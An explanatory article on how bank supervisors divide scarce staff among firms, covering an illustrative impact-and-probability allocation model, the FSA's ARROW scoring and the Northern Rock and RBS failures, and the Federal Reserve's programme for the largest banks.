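# How supervisors divide limited staff among firms, from banks to AI developers

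## Why supervisors cannot watch every firm equally

Supervision means that officials continually monitor individual firms, as distinct from writing the rules that apply to all of them. Banks are the main case. Governments supervise them because a bank's owners do not bear the full cost of its failure. Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, deposit insurance covers much of the rest, and a collapse can damage other banks and the wider economy. No authority has enough staff to follow every bank closely, so supervisors spend far more time on some than on others. Government institutes that test AI models now face a similar shortage.

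At the end of 2025, the US Federal Reserve supervised 3,316 community banking organisations, each with less than $10 billion in assets and together holding $3.1 trillion, according to its *Supervisory Developments* report. Eight very large banks held $16.7 trillion. If the Federal Reserve divided its staff time equally among the roughly 3,600 organisations it supervises, those eight banks, which hold nearly half the assets, would get about 0.2 percent of it.

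### What supervisors do

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2013) (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, described how its supervisors work when it opened. They start with regulatory returns, the standard financial reports that firms must file, and compare each firm with its peers. They also meet managers and directors. Sometimes they go on site to examine one area closely, such as a trading desk or the way a bank values its assets, by questioning staff, reading internal documents and running their own tests. Once a year they write to the firm's board about the few risks that worry them most, and they later check that the firm has acted. If a firm does not do what supervisors ask, or seems unlikely to, the PRA can restrict its business or fine it.

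American examiners put more weight on formal supervisory findings, which are deficiencies that they tell a firm to correct. An ordinary finding is called a "matter requiring attention". A "matter requiring immediate attention" is a more serious or lingering weakness that the firm must fix as a priority. Examiners can also lower the bank's confidential rating or pursue an enforcement action. According to a Federal Reserve explainer, examiners need a written record of what they told the bank to do in order to build an enforcement case later.

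The San Francisco Fed distinguishes regulation, which sets rules and guidelines for the banking system, from supervision, which examines the condition of individual banks and their compliance. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by two New York Fed economists and an MIT colleague, distinguishes the two by the information they use. Rule-writers rely on "hard" information, such as how much capital a bank holds, and set requirements in advance. Supervisors can also use "soft" information, such as whether a bank's executives sideline its risk managers in big decisions, and can choose their response after seeing it. That flexibility brings a risk of error, since a sound bank may look troubled or a troubled one sound. It also takes staff time at each firm, so a supervisor with enough staff to interview ten banks' boards cannot interview a thousand, even though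 a single capital rule can cover them all.

### Impact, probability and tiers

Supervisory attention, meaning the staff time, specialist skill and senior decision time that a supervisor spends on one firm, is scarce. Two quantities help determine which firms should get it. Impact is the harm to others if a firm fails or acts dangerously, however likely that is. Probability of failure is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period, such as a year. Multiplying them gives expected harm. For example, if a bank's failure would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is 50 units.

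Minimizing expected harm differs from minimizing the number of failures. Under UK law, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is explicitly not required to prevent every failure, and an authority with that remit can tolerate several small, orderly failures more easily than one large, chaotic one. The PRA's later guide (2023) ties the intensity of supervision mainly to a firm's impact, its closeness to failure, its resolvability (how easily the authorities could wind it up without disruption) and the PRA's statutory obligations. Resolvability matters because it reduces the harm a failure does.

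Supervisors usually group firms into tiers and give the firms in each tier a similar amount of attention, rather than calculating a separate allocation for every firm. The gaps between tiers can be very wide. In 2013 the PRA assigned about 250 supervisors to its 25 or so highest-impact firms, or about ten per firm, and about 150 to the bottom 1,300, or roughly one for every nine firms.

Two further devices keep firms in the lower tiers from being overlooked. One is minimum engagement, the least scrutiny that every firm in a tier receives, whatever its apparent risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, applies its core principles to the supervision of all banks but lets the intensity vary with risk and systemic importance. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* describes the general requirement as a full on-site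 examination at least once every 12 months. Authorities can relax such minimums to free staff for other work or to reduce the burden on firms. A September 2026 entry on the Federal Reserve's *Vice Chair for Supervision Speeches and Testimonies* page records that US agencies made more community banks eligible for an 18-month cycle, and FIN's *PRA publishes 2026 supervisory plans* (2026) reported that the PRA was moving its periodic supervisory meetings to a two-year cycle.

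A trigger is an event or measurement that moves a firm to closer scrutiny before its next scheduled review. In 2013, the PRA relied almost entirely on triggers to supervise its lowest tier of firms. Those firms had no named supervisor and no fixed schedule of visits. Software checked their returns and flagged outliers, and a person generally looked at an individual firm only after an alert, a request from the firm or some sign of trouble.

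### An illustrative allocation model

A small model makes the trade-off exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no supervisor uses it in this form.

First some notation:

- L_i is the harm that firm i causes if it fails.
- p_i is its probability of failure with no supervision.
- a_i is the staff time that it receives.
- k measures how fast staff time reduces the probability.
- A is the total staff time available.

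With a_i units of attention, firm i fails with probability p_i·exp(−k·a_i). Each extra unit therefore removes the same fraction of whatever probability remains. With k = 0.1 that fraction is just under a tenth, and about seven units halve the risk. The supervisor's problem is to

minimise Σ L_i·p_i·exp(−k·a_i), subject to Σ a_i = A and every a_i ≥ 0.

One more unit of time at firm i reduces expected harm by approximately k·L_i·p_i·exp(−k·a_i). Suppose this figure is 3 at one firm and 2 at another. Moving a small amount of time from the second firm to the first then lowers total harm, at a rate of about 1 per unit moved. The supervisor can go on gaining in this way until the figures are equal, and this gives the rule: **an extra hour must reduce harm by the same amount at every firm that receives any time.** Call that common amount λ. A firm where even the first hour would achieve less than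 λ should get nothing. Solving for the time gives

a_i = (1/k)·ln(k·L_i·p_i / λ), or zero if that is negative,

with λ set so that the times add up to A. Economists call λ the shadow cost of staff time, because it measures what the supervisor gives up elsewhere by spending an hour here.

In this example, three firms have harms of 1,000, 100 and 10, each with p = 0.05, and the other values are k = 0.1 and A = 60. The first two columns of results below show the answer for these values, and the last two show it after the smallest firm's probability rises to 0.5.

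| Firm | Harm if it fails | Time, all p = 0.05 | Expected harm left | Time, small firm's p = 0.5 | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 41.5 | 0.79 | 35.4 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 100 | 18.5 | 0.79 | 12.3 | 1.46 |
| Small | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 1.46 |

In the first case, total expected harm falls from 55.5 with no supervision to about 2.1. Giving each firm 20 units of time would leave 7.5. Dividing the time in proportion to harm would leave 3.6. This would still be wasteful, because the large firm would get 54 units and the last dozen would achieve very little.

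So attention rises with impact, but less than proportionately. The large firm is ten times as dangerous as the medium one but gets only 2.2 times the attention. This is because the formula uses a logarithm, so among firms that get any time, each tenfold increase in expected harm adds the same 23 units of attention.

In the first case, the supervisor rationally gives the small firm nothing, because its first hour would remove harm at a rate of 0.05, against 0.079 at the other two. The small firm is still as likely to fail as the others were before anyone supervised them. It would receive some staff time if the budget were more than about 69 units, and with fewer than 23 the medium firm would get nothing either.

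The division of time also changes when risk changes. The small firm starts to receive time once its probability of harm passes roughly 8 percent. At 50 percent it receives exactly as much as the medium firm, because a tenth of the harm at ten times the probability gives the same expected harm. That time comes from the other two firms, which lose 6.2 units each.

### How the illustration compares with real staff hours

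Records of how examiners spend their time support some of this. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) built a much fuller model with the same basic structure, in which supervisors minimise a weighted sum of banks' distress probabilities under a fixed budget of hours. They fitted it to the hours that Federal Reserve staff logged from 1998 to 2014.

The evidence that supervisory hours rise less than proportionately with bank size is weaker than the illustration implies. In an earlier post for Liberty Street Economics, the same economists estimated that a bank twice as large gets 62 percent more hours. In the later paper, hours rise almost one for one with assets, or by about 0.8 percent for each 1 percent once the regression treats large banks separately. Eisenbach and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Supervising a 10 percent larger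 bank equally well takes only about 6 percent more hours, but supervisors care disproportionately about distress at large banks, which raises the total. The illustration includes neither effect. It assumes that an hour cuts risk by the same fraction at a giant bank as at a small one, and its first lesson depends quite heavily on that assumption.

Supervisors spend more hours on riskier banks. In the 2016 estimates, a bank rated 3 on the five-point scale, where 1 is safest, received 66 percent more hours than a bank rated 1. When banks in a Federal Reserve district got into trouble, supervisors found the extra hours by spending less time on small banks, but they did not cut the time they spent on large ones.

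Even the safest-rated banks in the data received some hours, which the economists read as a sign that part of the work is simple monitoring. The sample cannot show whether some of the smallest firms received none. It excludes institutions with less than $1 billion in assets, partly because staff often logged work on the smallest ones against a general portfolio rather than a named bank.

The equal-value rule does not hold across the twelve Federal Reserve districts, each of which has its own supervisory staff. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an extra hour of supervision was worth more in some districts than in others, and average distress was higher as a result.

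### What the model omits

The model assumes the supervisor already knows p, which is its most serious omission. In practice, staff have to examine a firm to learn how risky it is, and this takes up the same limited hours. Suppose the small firm's true probability is 0.5 but the supervisor still believes it is 0.05 and leaves the firm alone. Expected harm is then about 6.6 instead of the 4.4 that the right allocation would achieve, and the supervisor could not detect the mistake from its own figures. This is the strongest argument for minimum engagement, which looks like waste in the table above. It is also a reason to be careful with counts of findings. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 121 findings outstanding at its eight largest banks, about 15 each, and 1,007 at community organisations, about one for every three organisations. More can go wrong at large banks, but examiners also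 spend far more time looking for problems there.

Firms also react to being watched. According to Liberty Street Economics, monitoring both improves the supervisor's information and discourages the bank from taking excessive risk. A firm that knows the model assigns it no staff loses that discouragement, so its p would tend to rise. In 2013 the PRA partly guarded against this by reserving the right to carry out on-site work at any firm at any time, after a period of notice.

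The objective also adds up the three harms as though each failure were independent. Banks lend to one another and often hold similar assets, and depositors who see one fail may withdraw their money from others like it. The Prudential Regulation Authority gave this as a reason for monitoring its smallest firms at all, citing the UK's "small banks" crisis of the 1990s, when several failed together because of a common exposure. Ten firms with a harm of 10 each can do much more than 100 units of damage if they fail in the same month, but a model that counts each firm's harm separately might still allocate no supervision to any of them.

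Finally, the term exp(−k·a_i) assumes that hours of supervision directly lower risk, but they do so only when they change what a firm does. Eisenbach and colleagues write that supervisors usually bring about such changes through corrective actions, such as limiting a bank's growth, restricting its activities or ordering it to sell assets. If examiners spend 40 units on a bank and write up the problem accurately but never make the bank fix it, k for those hours is close to zero.

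## Impact and probability scores before 2008, and the failure of Northern Rock

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised most British financial firms until 2013, used something close to the allocation model above in its daily work. It oversaw both the soundness of firms and their treatment of customers. From the early 2000s it scored firms under ARROW, the Advanced Risk-Responsive Operating Framework.

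### How ARROW turned scores into attention

The FSA measured a firm's risk by impact and probability and aimed to supervise riskier firms more intensively, according to the April 2008 text of its handbook, which is preserved in the PRA Rulebook.

Supervisors calculated impact mainly from figures that firms already reported, but scoring probability took more judgement. According to the FSA's report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), staff began with the risks in a firm's products and lines of business. They then adjusted for its controls, management and culture, and for the capital and liquidity (cash and assets it could quickly sell) that would cushion a loss. A bank got a lower probability score if its managers impressed the FSA.

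Harm here meant harm to the FSA's legal objectives. Louise Pryor, an actuary who summarised the first version of the scheme, lists these as market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. A firm could therefore score badly for mis-selling pensions as well as for being close to collapse.

Pryor describes four categories of firm, from A, which could expect a "close and continuous" relationship, to D, which could expect little or no individual contact. After the FSA revised the scheme in 2006, it rated firms low, medium low, medium high or high. Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework* reported that this rating determined how intensively the FSA responded.

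The FSA reviewed large banks in cycles, typically of about two years. The supervisory team visited the bank, scored it and took its proposals to an internal panel, which compared the bank with its peers and set the date of the next review. The FSA then sent the bank's board a letter about the main risks and a "risk mitigation programme", which listed what the bank had to fix. Between reviews, the team held scheduled meetings with executives, and a separate department monitored the bank's capital and liquidity returns and reported any breaches.

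From 2006, firms could also earn a "regulatory dividend". If the FSA thought a firm was well run and cooperative, it might review the firm less often, ask for fewer fixes or rely more on the firm's own managers.

### The American minimum

American supervisors also scored banks, but the score had much less influence on how often they visited a bank. Examiners grade a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Since 1997 they have also graded its sensitivity to market risks such as changes in interest rates. The initials spell CAMELS, and the overall grade runs from 1 (best) to 5.

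The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, describes in *History of the Eighties* how supervisors had earlier shifted from on-site examination towards off-site surveillance, partly because banks' data returns had become more comprehensive. But in 1991 Congress required annual on-site examinations.

Small, healthy banks could wait 18 months between examinations. At first, only banks with the top grade and no more than $100 million in assets qualified. The OCC (1997), which supervises national banks, and the other agencies jointly raised the limit to $250 million and admitted banks with the second-best grade, as long as they were well capitalised, well managed and free of enforcement proceedings. The limit later rose to $500 million, and then to $1 billion under a law of December 2015 that the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC (2016) put into effect.

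So a good grade extended the time between examinations by six months for a small American bank, but not for a large one. An ARROW panel had much more freedom and could give even a high-impact bank three years between assessments.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a bank that grew in about ten years into the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender. US diplomats, in a cable reprinted in Scoop's *Cablegate*, wrote that it had paid for this expansion with short-term borrowing from other banks rather than with customers' deposits. It also relied on securitisation, selling investors claims on packages of its mortgages. The bank could fund itself this way only while lenders kept renewing their loans, which they stopped doing in August 2007.

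On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had received emergency support from the Bank of England. Long queues formed outside its branches the next day. The *Fifth Report* of the Treasury Select Committee, a committee of MPs, called this the first UK bank run since Victorian times. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008. The committee held the directors chiefly responsible for their "reckless business model" but also criticised the FSA.

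The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007, and the FSA published a summary in March 2008. The bank's impact score was high, but its probability score was too low. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs in 2007 that the authority had wrongly thought Northern Rock very unlikely to get into trouble, as Professional Adviser's *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis* reported.

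The last full review took place in February 2006. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the supervisory team proposed a two-year gap before the next one and managers extended it to three. The auditors could not fully reconstruct the run-up to that review because staff had not recorded key meetings.

The panel also saw no serious financial analysis of the bank, because the FSA's standard practice did not require one. Such an analysis would have compared Northern Rock's growth targets, thin margins and reliance on wholesale funding with those of its peers. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) adds that an impending retirement was one of the few issues the review singled out for continuing supervision.

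The FSA issued no action plan after the review. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reported that Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without one, which left scheduled meetings as the main check on the bank. Supervisors held eight of these in just over two and a half years. Two were by telephone, and five took place on the same day, so the eight meetings fell on at most four days. Moore gives an average of 43 meetings for the big banks. The FSA later gave even higher estimates for the five largest retail groups, with 41 in 2005 alone and 59 in 2006.

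Responsibility for the bank also passed through three departments, including one that dealt with insurers. Each had a different head, and according to Walsh (2008), none of the three heads ever met with the bank.

Judged by dates alone, the three-year interval mattered less than the criticism at the time suggested. A two-year interval would have put the next review in February 2008, five months after the run. An annual rule like the American one would have required a review by February 2007, about six months before the funding dried up, but a review without financial analysis might well have missed the danger again.

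The longer interval did damage mainly by making a wrong score harder to detect. A low probability score led to infrequent assessments, no action plan and few meetings, which left the FSA with few chances to discover the error. A fixed interval limits how long such an error can last, but it does not ensure that examiners find the right problem or press the bank to fix it. Silicon Valley Bank grew rapidly and failed in 2023 under the American system, which uses fixed intervals.

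### The Royal Bank of Scotland

According to *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, a press release carried by Mondo Visione, the FSA's auditors placed Northern Rock at the "extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms they compared. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is a better guide to how the scheme normally worked. The FSA concluded in 2011 that the team supervising RBS had largely done what its managers expected, with one notable lapse over the bank's capital position in March 2008. RBS still needed emergency support in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion of capital.

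| Date | Supervisors on RBS | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 | Full ARROW review |
| October 2006 | 7.5 | Interim review, done from the desk |
| September 2007 | 5 | Full review, during the bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO |
| October 2007 | 4.5 | RBS and its partners complete the takeover |
| October 2008 | 7 | RBS fails |
| June 2011 | 23 | After the FSA's reforms |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 are half the size of the team that supervised both RBS and Barclays, its rival bidder for ABN AMRO. At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people in more than 50 countries, or about 50,000 for each supervisor.

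The team's workload grew as it lost staff. In 2007 it handled both banks' bids and ARROW reviews. It was also preparing for Basel II, the new international capital rules, and checking progress on the FSA's "Treating Customers Fairly" campaign. One person covered the investment banking arms of RBS and Barclays. That person left in September 2007, and a colleague added the work to their existing duties until a replacement arrived the following April.

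Staff later counted 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and its failure, above the average of 472 for the five largest retail groups. But only 119 of them were part of the regular schedule, against an average of 204.

RBS's impact score was high throughout, but its probability score stayed no worse than medium high until February 2008. The FSA did not rate any of the largest UK banks a high probability risk until May 2008, eight months after the run on Northern Rock. It had given RBS a regulatory dividend in both 2006 and 2007. The FSA's action plan for RBS shrank from 42 issues in 2005 to 16 in October 2007, when RBS had just taken over ABN AMRO and the FSA team supervising it was at its smallest.

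### Too few staff, or too much trust in managers?

There is much evidence that the FSA was short of staff. Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reported MPs' finding that the FSA "did not allocate sufficient resources or time" to the bank. Pollock wrote that the department for the major banks had lost 20 staff in four years, and that other tasks had "squeezed out" core work on risk. The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc*, the official report on a large bank that collapsed in October 2008, also blames the FSA's leaders for giving too few resources to supervising large banks.

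A general shortage of staff cannot explain why Northern Rock fared so much worse than RBS. A team of about seven held 50 scheduled meetings with RBS in 2005 and 2006. Writing an action plan or keeping a note of a meeting does not take a large staff. The FSA's reviewers saw no sign that anyone had refused the RBS team's requests for specialist help.

The RBS team had enough people to see one important danger. In 2005 it identified the size, concentration and growth of the bank's commercial property lending as a key risk. Supervisors considered capping the bank's commercial lending, but decided that growth targets were a matter for its executives and board, and asked for better stress tests instead. Twice as many supervisors with the same view of their job would probably have done the same. Staff numbers mattered more in supervising the investment bank, since one person could hardly have examined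 the holdings of two such businesses. But even there, supervisors usually checked systems and controls rather than the assets themselves.

The teams were also small partly because of a belief that supervisors should leave banks to their managers. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote back to reassure him, citing the fact that only six people supervised HSBC as evidence of restraint. The next year senior managers adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", which cut numbers further. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed concerned the soundness of banks.

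In the allocation model, a mistaken belief can produce a shortage of staff. If a supervisor underestimates every bank's probability of failure by the same factor, it still divides its hours among the banks in the same way, because their relative risks look the same. But each extra hour seems to prevent less harm, so the supervisor sees little reason to hire and some reason to move people to other work. The FSA made roughly this mistake. Its leaders shared the common view that financial innovation had made banks safer, and they gave fair treatment of customers priority over checks on whether banks could survive.

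On this evidence, trust in managers and markets explains most of what went wrong at RBS and much of the shortage of staff. It explains Northern Rock less well, because the staff responsible did not follow the FSA's own procedures for keeping records and staying in regular contact. The changes of department and the lack of oversight probably did more harm there. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, a news report on the audit, lists weak review by line managers, disengaged senior staff and the small number of people assigned to the bank among the main failings.

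### The Supervisory Enhancement Programme

The FSA's first response dealt mostly with staff and procedure. Its Supervisory Enhancement Programme, announced with the audit in March 2008, set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm and created a group of specialists to concentrate on such firms. Walsh reported that the FSA planned to add 100 staff within a year, for a total of more than 600. Sants called the earlier supervision of Northern Rock "unacceptable" and promised to complete the programme by the end of 2008, according to MPA's *FSA failed Northern Rock*.

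In the same announcement, the FSA's board reaffirmed its support for regulation by broad principles and repeated that firms' own boards and managers were mainly responsible for keeping the firms sound. Sants added that nobody could judge whether different supervision would have saved Northern Rock. The RBS case supports his caution to some extent, since supervisors met RBS constantly and it still failed.

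By the time RBS failed, the programme had brought the bank's supervisory team back to seven, its size in January 2005. The FSA made larger changes afterwards. It abandoned the regulatory dividend, which it now called a flawed concept, and increased its specialist risk staff from 87 in October 2008 to 253 in June 2011. In 2010 it began the Core Prudential Programme, a two-year cycle of detailed work on the eight largest deposit-takers. Staff examined each bank's business model, risk management, governance, capital and liquidity. More than 50 people took part in the assessment of RBS.

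This gave all eight banks a minimum level of engagement, however low their probability scores were. Three years later, the PRA replaced ARROW with its own scheme.

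## The Federal Reserve's dedicated teams for the largest banks, from 2010

The Federal Reserve reorganised its supervision of the largest banks after the same crisis. Its examiners work for twelve regional Reserve Banks, under a Board of Governors in Washington. According to the Federal Reserve, the crisis showed that supervisors of the biggest firms needed to look further ahead, treat firms more consistently and draw on more kinds of expertise. In 2010 the Fed created the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC), a group of senior officials. The programme named after it aims to make the largest banks less likely to fail, to limit the damage if one does, and to warn policymakers about weaknesses that could spread.

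The programme covers eight US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. These are the country's global systemically important banks (GSIBs), whose failure could disrupt the wider financial system. The programme once also covered some foreign banks and any nonbank firms that a council of regulators had designated as systemically important, according to the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institutions* page as archived in December 2020.

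The programme is now called the GSIB programme, and staff are rewriting its manuals to match, according to a Federal Reserve notice of January 2026. The Federal Reserve released the first of the existing manuals in December 2025. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said in the announcement that she had sought the release for many years (Federal Reserve, 2025). The text of the *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (Federal Reserve, 2025) dates from April 2025, before the name change, the staff cuts and the redesigned reviews.

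### Who examines and who decides

Each of the eight banks has a dedicated supervisory team, with a lead and usually two deputies, that follows its strategy, risks and management all year. The teams belong to the Reserve Banks of Boston, New York, Richmond and San Francisco, whose districts include the eight banks' headquarters. Each team handles contact with its bank, signs the letters and delivers the ratings.

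Four specialist programmes work across the teams, one each for capital, liquidity, governance and controls (which includes cybersecurity), and recovery and resolution. Their staff come from across the Federal Reserve and study the same subject at several banks. The recovery and resolution programme checks whether a bank could recover from severe stress, or fail without bringing down other banks. A fifth programme looks for emerging risks but issues no ratings or findings.

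An Operating Committee of senior officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks runs the programme. Its chair, a Board official, has the final say on the yearly plan and on every bank's annual ratings. The LISCC only advises. A manager from the relevant specialist programme and the leaders of the supervisory team dedicated to the bank decide together on individual findings. If any of them disagrees, the question goes to more senior managers.

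Officials plan the year's work for all eight banks at once. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, a public guide to the programme, explains that this lets the plan reflect the biggest risks to each bank and to the group as a whole.

Much of the plan is compulsory. The Federal Reserve's manual requires annual reviews of each bank's capital, liquidity, board effectiveness, core business lines and preparations for failure. For some other subjects, such as internal audit and loan underwriting, it combines annual work with a three-year cycle. This minimum is demanding because a good rating does not excuse a bank from it.

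Staff choose the remaining work because they are already worried about an area, because something has gone wrong at the bank or one of its peers, or because nobody has looked at a subject recently. Checking neglected subjects makes it harder for a mistaken low score to go unnoticed, as Northern Rock's did.

### Horizontal reviews before 2026

In a horizontal review, the programme's examiners look at the same issue at several firms at once. A single "common team" can visit every bank in the review, which the manual recommends when an activity is new or supervisors know little about it. Alternatively, separate teams, typically the ones dedicated to each bank, can ask the same questions under a "common scope". Either way, one examiner takes charge at each bank and writes up that bank's results, and a lead examiner then compares the banks in an overall memo.

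The main annual example is the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. Examiners assess how each bank plans its capital, including whether its projections for a severe downturn are reliable. A similar exercise for liquidity tests banks' assumptions about how much cash they would need under stress.

Examiners could adapt the questions to a GSIB's particular risks. Reviews of the other large banks were more uniform. According to the Federal Reserve, until 2026 each review covered all or nearly all of these banks with the same scope. That made the banks easy to compare, but it also sent examiners to banks where the issue under review may have mattered little.

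Examiners review a single bank when they need detailed knowledge of its structure, already understand normal practice in the industry, or face a problem too urgent to wait for a wider review.

### From an examination to a repair

An examination begins on paper. Managers must review its scope at least 50 days before it starts, and the bank receives a request for documents about two weeks after that. Once the main examination work ends, the Federal Reserve's timetable runs as follows:

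| Days after the work ends | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | Each examiner drafts conclusions |
| 21 | The examiner in charge combines them |
| 35 | Managers debate the proposed findings at a "vetting" |
| 45 | A second vetting, if the case needs one |
| 60 | Deadline for the letter to the bank |

A second vetting may follow if someone disagrees, if the findings could change a rating, or if officials are considering enforcement action. At these meetings, managers often compare the problem with similar ones at other banks.

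The bank generally has 45 days to send a plan for fixing the problem, and staff must check its progress at least every 90 days. The bank's internal auditors normally confirm the fix before examiners verify it. If the auditors are effective, examiners can rely on their work for a matter requiring attention, after checking its quality. Examiners can rely on it only in part for a matter requiring immediate attention, and they must do their own tests for the terms of an enforcement action. Simple cases take one to three examiners up to ten working days.

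The American procedure assigns someone to follow each finding until the bank has dealt with it, whereas the FSA left Northern Rock without an action plan.

At the end of the year, each bank receives three ratings, for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. These ratings are based only on examinations, but what supervisors learn from routine meetings and the bank's internal reports can prompt an examination.

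### The four portfolios

The GSIB programme is the top tier of a larger system, in which the Federal Reserve sorts US banking organisations into four portfolios, mainly by total assets. The table shows the portfolios at the end of 2025, with averages calculated from its totals.

| Portfolio | Assets of each firm | Organisations | Total assets | Average assets | Average findings outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
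| Community | Under $10 billion | 3,316 | $3.1 trillion | $0.9 billion | 0.3 |
| Regional | $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | $3.1 trillion | $32 billion | 1.6 |
| Other large | $100 billion or more | 16 | $5.2 trillion | $325 billion | 10 |
| GSIB | The eight listed above | 8 | $16.7 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 15 |

Foreign banks' US operations fall into the two middle portfolios. Seventeen foreign banks with at least $100 billion each in US assets together hold $4.5 trillion, and 140 smaller ones hold $1.3 trillion.

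The 98 regional banks together hold as much as all 3,316 community organisations. The average GSIB is more than 2,200 times the size of the average community organisation.

Larger banks have more findings, but findings rise more slowly than assets. The average bank in the "other large" group has ten times the assets of the average regional bank and about six times as many findings. The average GSIB has more than six times the assets of the average "other large" bank but only one and a half times as many findings. This is roughly what one would expect if attention rises less than proportionately with impact, but the evidence is weak because a single finding at a GSIB could take far more staff time to resolve than one at a smaller bank.

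### What changes when a bank crosses a threshold

Each portfolio has its own supervisory programme, so a growing bank eventually passes to different managers and examiners. Silicon Valley Bank moved when its assets reached $100 billion, not long before it failed. The new staff may have more experience with large banks but know less about the bank itself.

The rating system also changes at $100 billion. Below that size, supervisors rate a holding company (the parent that owns the bank) on its risk management, its financial condition and its "impact", meaning the danger that the rest of the group poses to its banks. Above it, they use the same three ratings as for a GSIB. They give the bank itself a CAMELS rating whatever its size.

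Until January 2026, a large group lost its "well-managed" status if any one of its three ratings was unsatisfactory. According to the Federal Reserve, a financial group without that status generally needs approval before it can enter certain new businesses or buy companies in them.

Supervisors examine larger banks more often and in more depth. They examine smaller banks in good condition every 12 to 18 months, but they monitor banks with more than $100 billion in assets continuously and typically examine them several times a year. They also look at how these larger banks would recover from a crisis or fail in an orderly way. GSIBs also undergo the full list of annual reviews.

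Supervisory attention therefore jumps at a size threshold, though impact hardly changes there. A bank with $101 billion in assets would do about as much damage as one with $99 billion, and the allocation model would give the two almost the same amount of time. Fixed thresholds are easier to administer, and a bank cannot easily avoid one by arguing. But they are based on size, and a bank's risk can rise well before it reaches the next threshold. Supervisors in the lower portfolio then have to notice the change and find the extra staff themselves.

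### The case for central teams

The main argument for running the programme centrally is that it lets supervisors compare banks. An examiner who knows only one bank may not realise that its controls are weaker than those at every other bank. The FSA lacked a peer comparison for Northern Rock. A horizontal review would have made that comparison a normal part of the work, provided the review covered the right subject.

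Central planning can also move staff to where they are most useful. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the value of supervisory hours varied across districts, which suggests that local allocation wasted some time. Their data include many banks far smaller than the GSIBs, so the finding supports central allocation in general more than it supports LISCC in particular.

The other argument concerns capture, the risk that examiners who spend years with one bank start to see its problems as its managers do. The Federal Reserve generally limits a dedicated team's leader to five years in the post. A manager from outside the team must also agree to its findings. When an examiner leaves to work for a supervised bank, staff review whether the prospect of the job affected that examiner's findings.

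Other rules protect examiners who disagree with their colleagues. Under the Federal Reserve's manual, nobody else may change the conclusions in an examiner's memo. The examiner in charge can add comments or correct the grammar, but must record any disagreement separately. An examiner who still feels ignored can take the matter to an independent contact. These rules are sensible, but their existence is only weak evidence that they work.

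The RBS case suggests that central control can only partly prevent deference to banks, because deference at the FSA also came from the top. LISCC makes it harder for one bank to win over its supervisors, but if the officials at the centre are too trusting, they can weaken the supervision of all eight banks.

### The case against

Central specialists know less about each bank, and the manual's procedures largely reflect this. Before they settle the scope of a review, they must ask the dedicated team whether it suits the bank. They must also check that the team doesn't already have the documents they plan to request. The dedicated teams exist partly to solve this problem, but the arrangement requires two groups to agree on most of the important documents.

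Reaching that agreement takes time. If an examination lasts two weeks and every step takes as long as the timetable allows, about four months pass between approval of its scope and the letter to the bank. The bank may then take another six weeks to send its plan for fixing the problem. A concern that arises in a routine meeting generally has to go through an examination before it can become a formal finding.

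The process also takes staff time. Managers check each main document for substance, working links and correct page numbers. The programme's central office then reviews a sample of the dedicated teams' examinations, aiming to cover at least a quarter.

The Federal Reserve has tried to limit the delay. The manual makes a named person responsible for each decision, so a committee does not have to reach full agreement. Senior managers can also approve a faster examination at any time of year, with three to five examiners, a narrower scope and an email in place of the formal opening letter. Even so, a second vetting is most likely to be needed in serious cases, where a rating or an enforcement action is at stake.

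Distance seems a smaller problem than speed for these eight banks, since each has its own permanent team. The run on Northern Rock came only weeks after its funding dried up, which is less time than LISCC examiners have to send a letter after finishing their work. The programme can therefore help only if examiners find a weakness, and the bank starts to fix it, months before a run begins.

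## The UK's impact categories and stages of intervention, from 2013

When the PRA replaced the FSA as supervisor of banks and insurers in April 2013, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over supervising how firms treat their customers. The PRA still asks ARROW's two questions, how much harm a firm could do and how likely it is to fail, and answers them on separate scales. The PRA tells each firm its impact category but not how close to failure supervisors think the firm is.

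### Potential impact

Potential impact is a firm's capacity to disrupt the UK financial system. A firm can do this by failing, by running into financial or operational trouble, or through the way it carries on its business. In its guide of July 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority sorts banks, building societies, credit unions and major investment firms into four categories:

| Category | Capacity to disrupt the UK financial system |
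|---|---|
| 1 | Very significant disruption |
| 2 | Some disruption |
| 3 | Minor disruption from one firm, more if a whole sector is in difficulty |
| 4 | Almost none from one firm, but some if a whole sector is in difficulty |

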